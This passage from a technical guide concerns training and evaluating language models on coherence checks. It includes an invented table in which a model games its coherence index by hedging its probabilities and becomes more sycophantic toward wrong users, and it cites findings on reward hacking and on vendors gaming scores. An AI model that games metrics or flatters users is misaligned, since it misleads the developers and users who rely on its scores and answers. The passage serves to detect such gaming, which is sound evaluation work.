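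A developer without enough correct answers to train on may still want to train on coherence, preferably as one penalty among other training signals. A high score on the checks used in training then shows that the training worked as intended, but only the held-out checks and the accuracy tests can show whether the model improved.

### Signs of gaming during training

A developer who does train on coherence should measure four other things before and after:

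- **Accuracy**, together with the Brier score.
- **The spread of answers**, both within a question (how far the probabilities are from even) and across cases (how often the model gives its most common answer).
- **Held-out checks** from families that the training didn't touch.
- **Behaviour** that the index doesn't cover. Africa and Mani, whose consistency training usually reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, call for careful auditing when developers use it in critical systems.

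In this invented example, a developer trains a model on negation and paraphrase checks, and its coherence index rises from 70 to 85. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model is equally confident in all its yes/no answers. The last column shows what a sound improvement might have looked like.

| Measure | Before | After | Sound improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence index | 70 | 85 | 85 |
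| Held-out checks on merging and splitting options | 50 | 38 | 62 |
| Accuracy on yes/no questions | 86% | 84% | 88% |
| Probability given to the favoured answer | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Average squared error | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Share of "yes" answers | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Agrees with a user's wrong answer | 20% | 31% | 19% |

The model has learned to hedge, since it is right 84% of the time but its stated confidence is now only 64%. A developer who looked only at the index and accuracy might miss this, because coherence rose by 15 points and accuracy fell by only 2. Hedging explains the larger squared error and probably the fall on the held-out checks, because flat answers tend to fail the merging and splitting rules. The share of "yes" answers has hardly changed, which rules out a collapse onto one answer. Hedging doesn't explain why the model agrees more often with users who are wrong,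 which needs separate investigation.

The developer can test the diagnosis by sharpening the probabilities again, so that the model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.84, which matches its accuracy. The squared error then falls to about 0.13. If the index also drops back to around 70, the training did little except flatten the probabilities.

Developers need to take these measurements throughout a run, because a collapse can come late. It also helps to decide beforehand when to stop. For instance, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* labels a version as overfitting when its gain on the validation data exceeds its gain on held-out data by more than 10%. A developer could set a similar limit on the gap between trained and held-out checks, as long as they don't also use the held-out checks to choose the final version.

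### Pressure and secrecy

No protocol removes the incentive to game a score that people use to make decisions. If buyers choose models by their coherence scores, vendors profit from raising those scores in the easiest way available, and blocking one way makes the others more attractive. Hughes and Nguyen expect their own test to face the same risk once its questions are public.

Keeping questions private reduces this risk but makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can look up the faulty Chinese translation in JevBench, but a similar error in a private test could lower careful models' scores for years. A vendor who loses a contract over a private score can't check whether the test was fair, and the buyer has to trust the evaluator.

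An evaluator can restore some of that scrutiny by publishing a hash of the private questions before testing and the questions themselves once a new set replaces them. Outsiders could then check the questions for errors and confirm that nobody had changed them, though by then some buyers would already have chosen a model based on the score.
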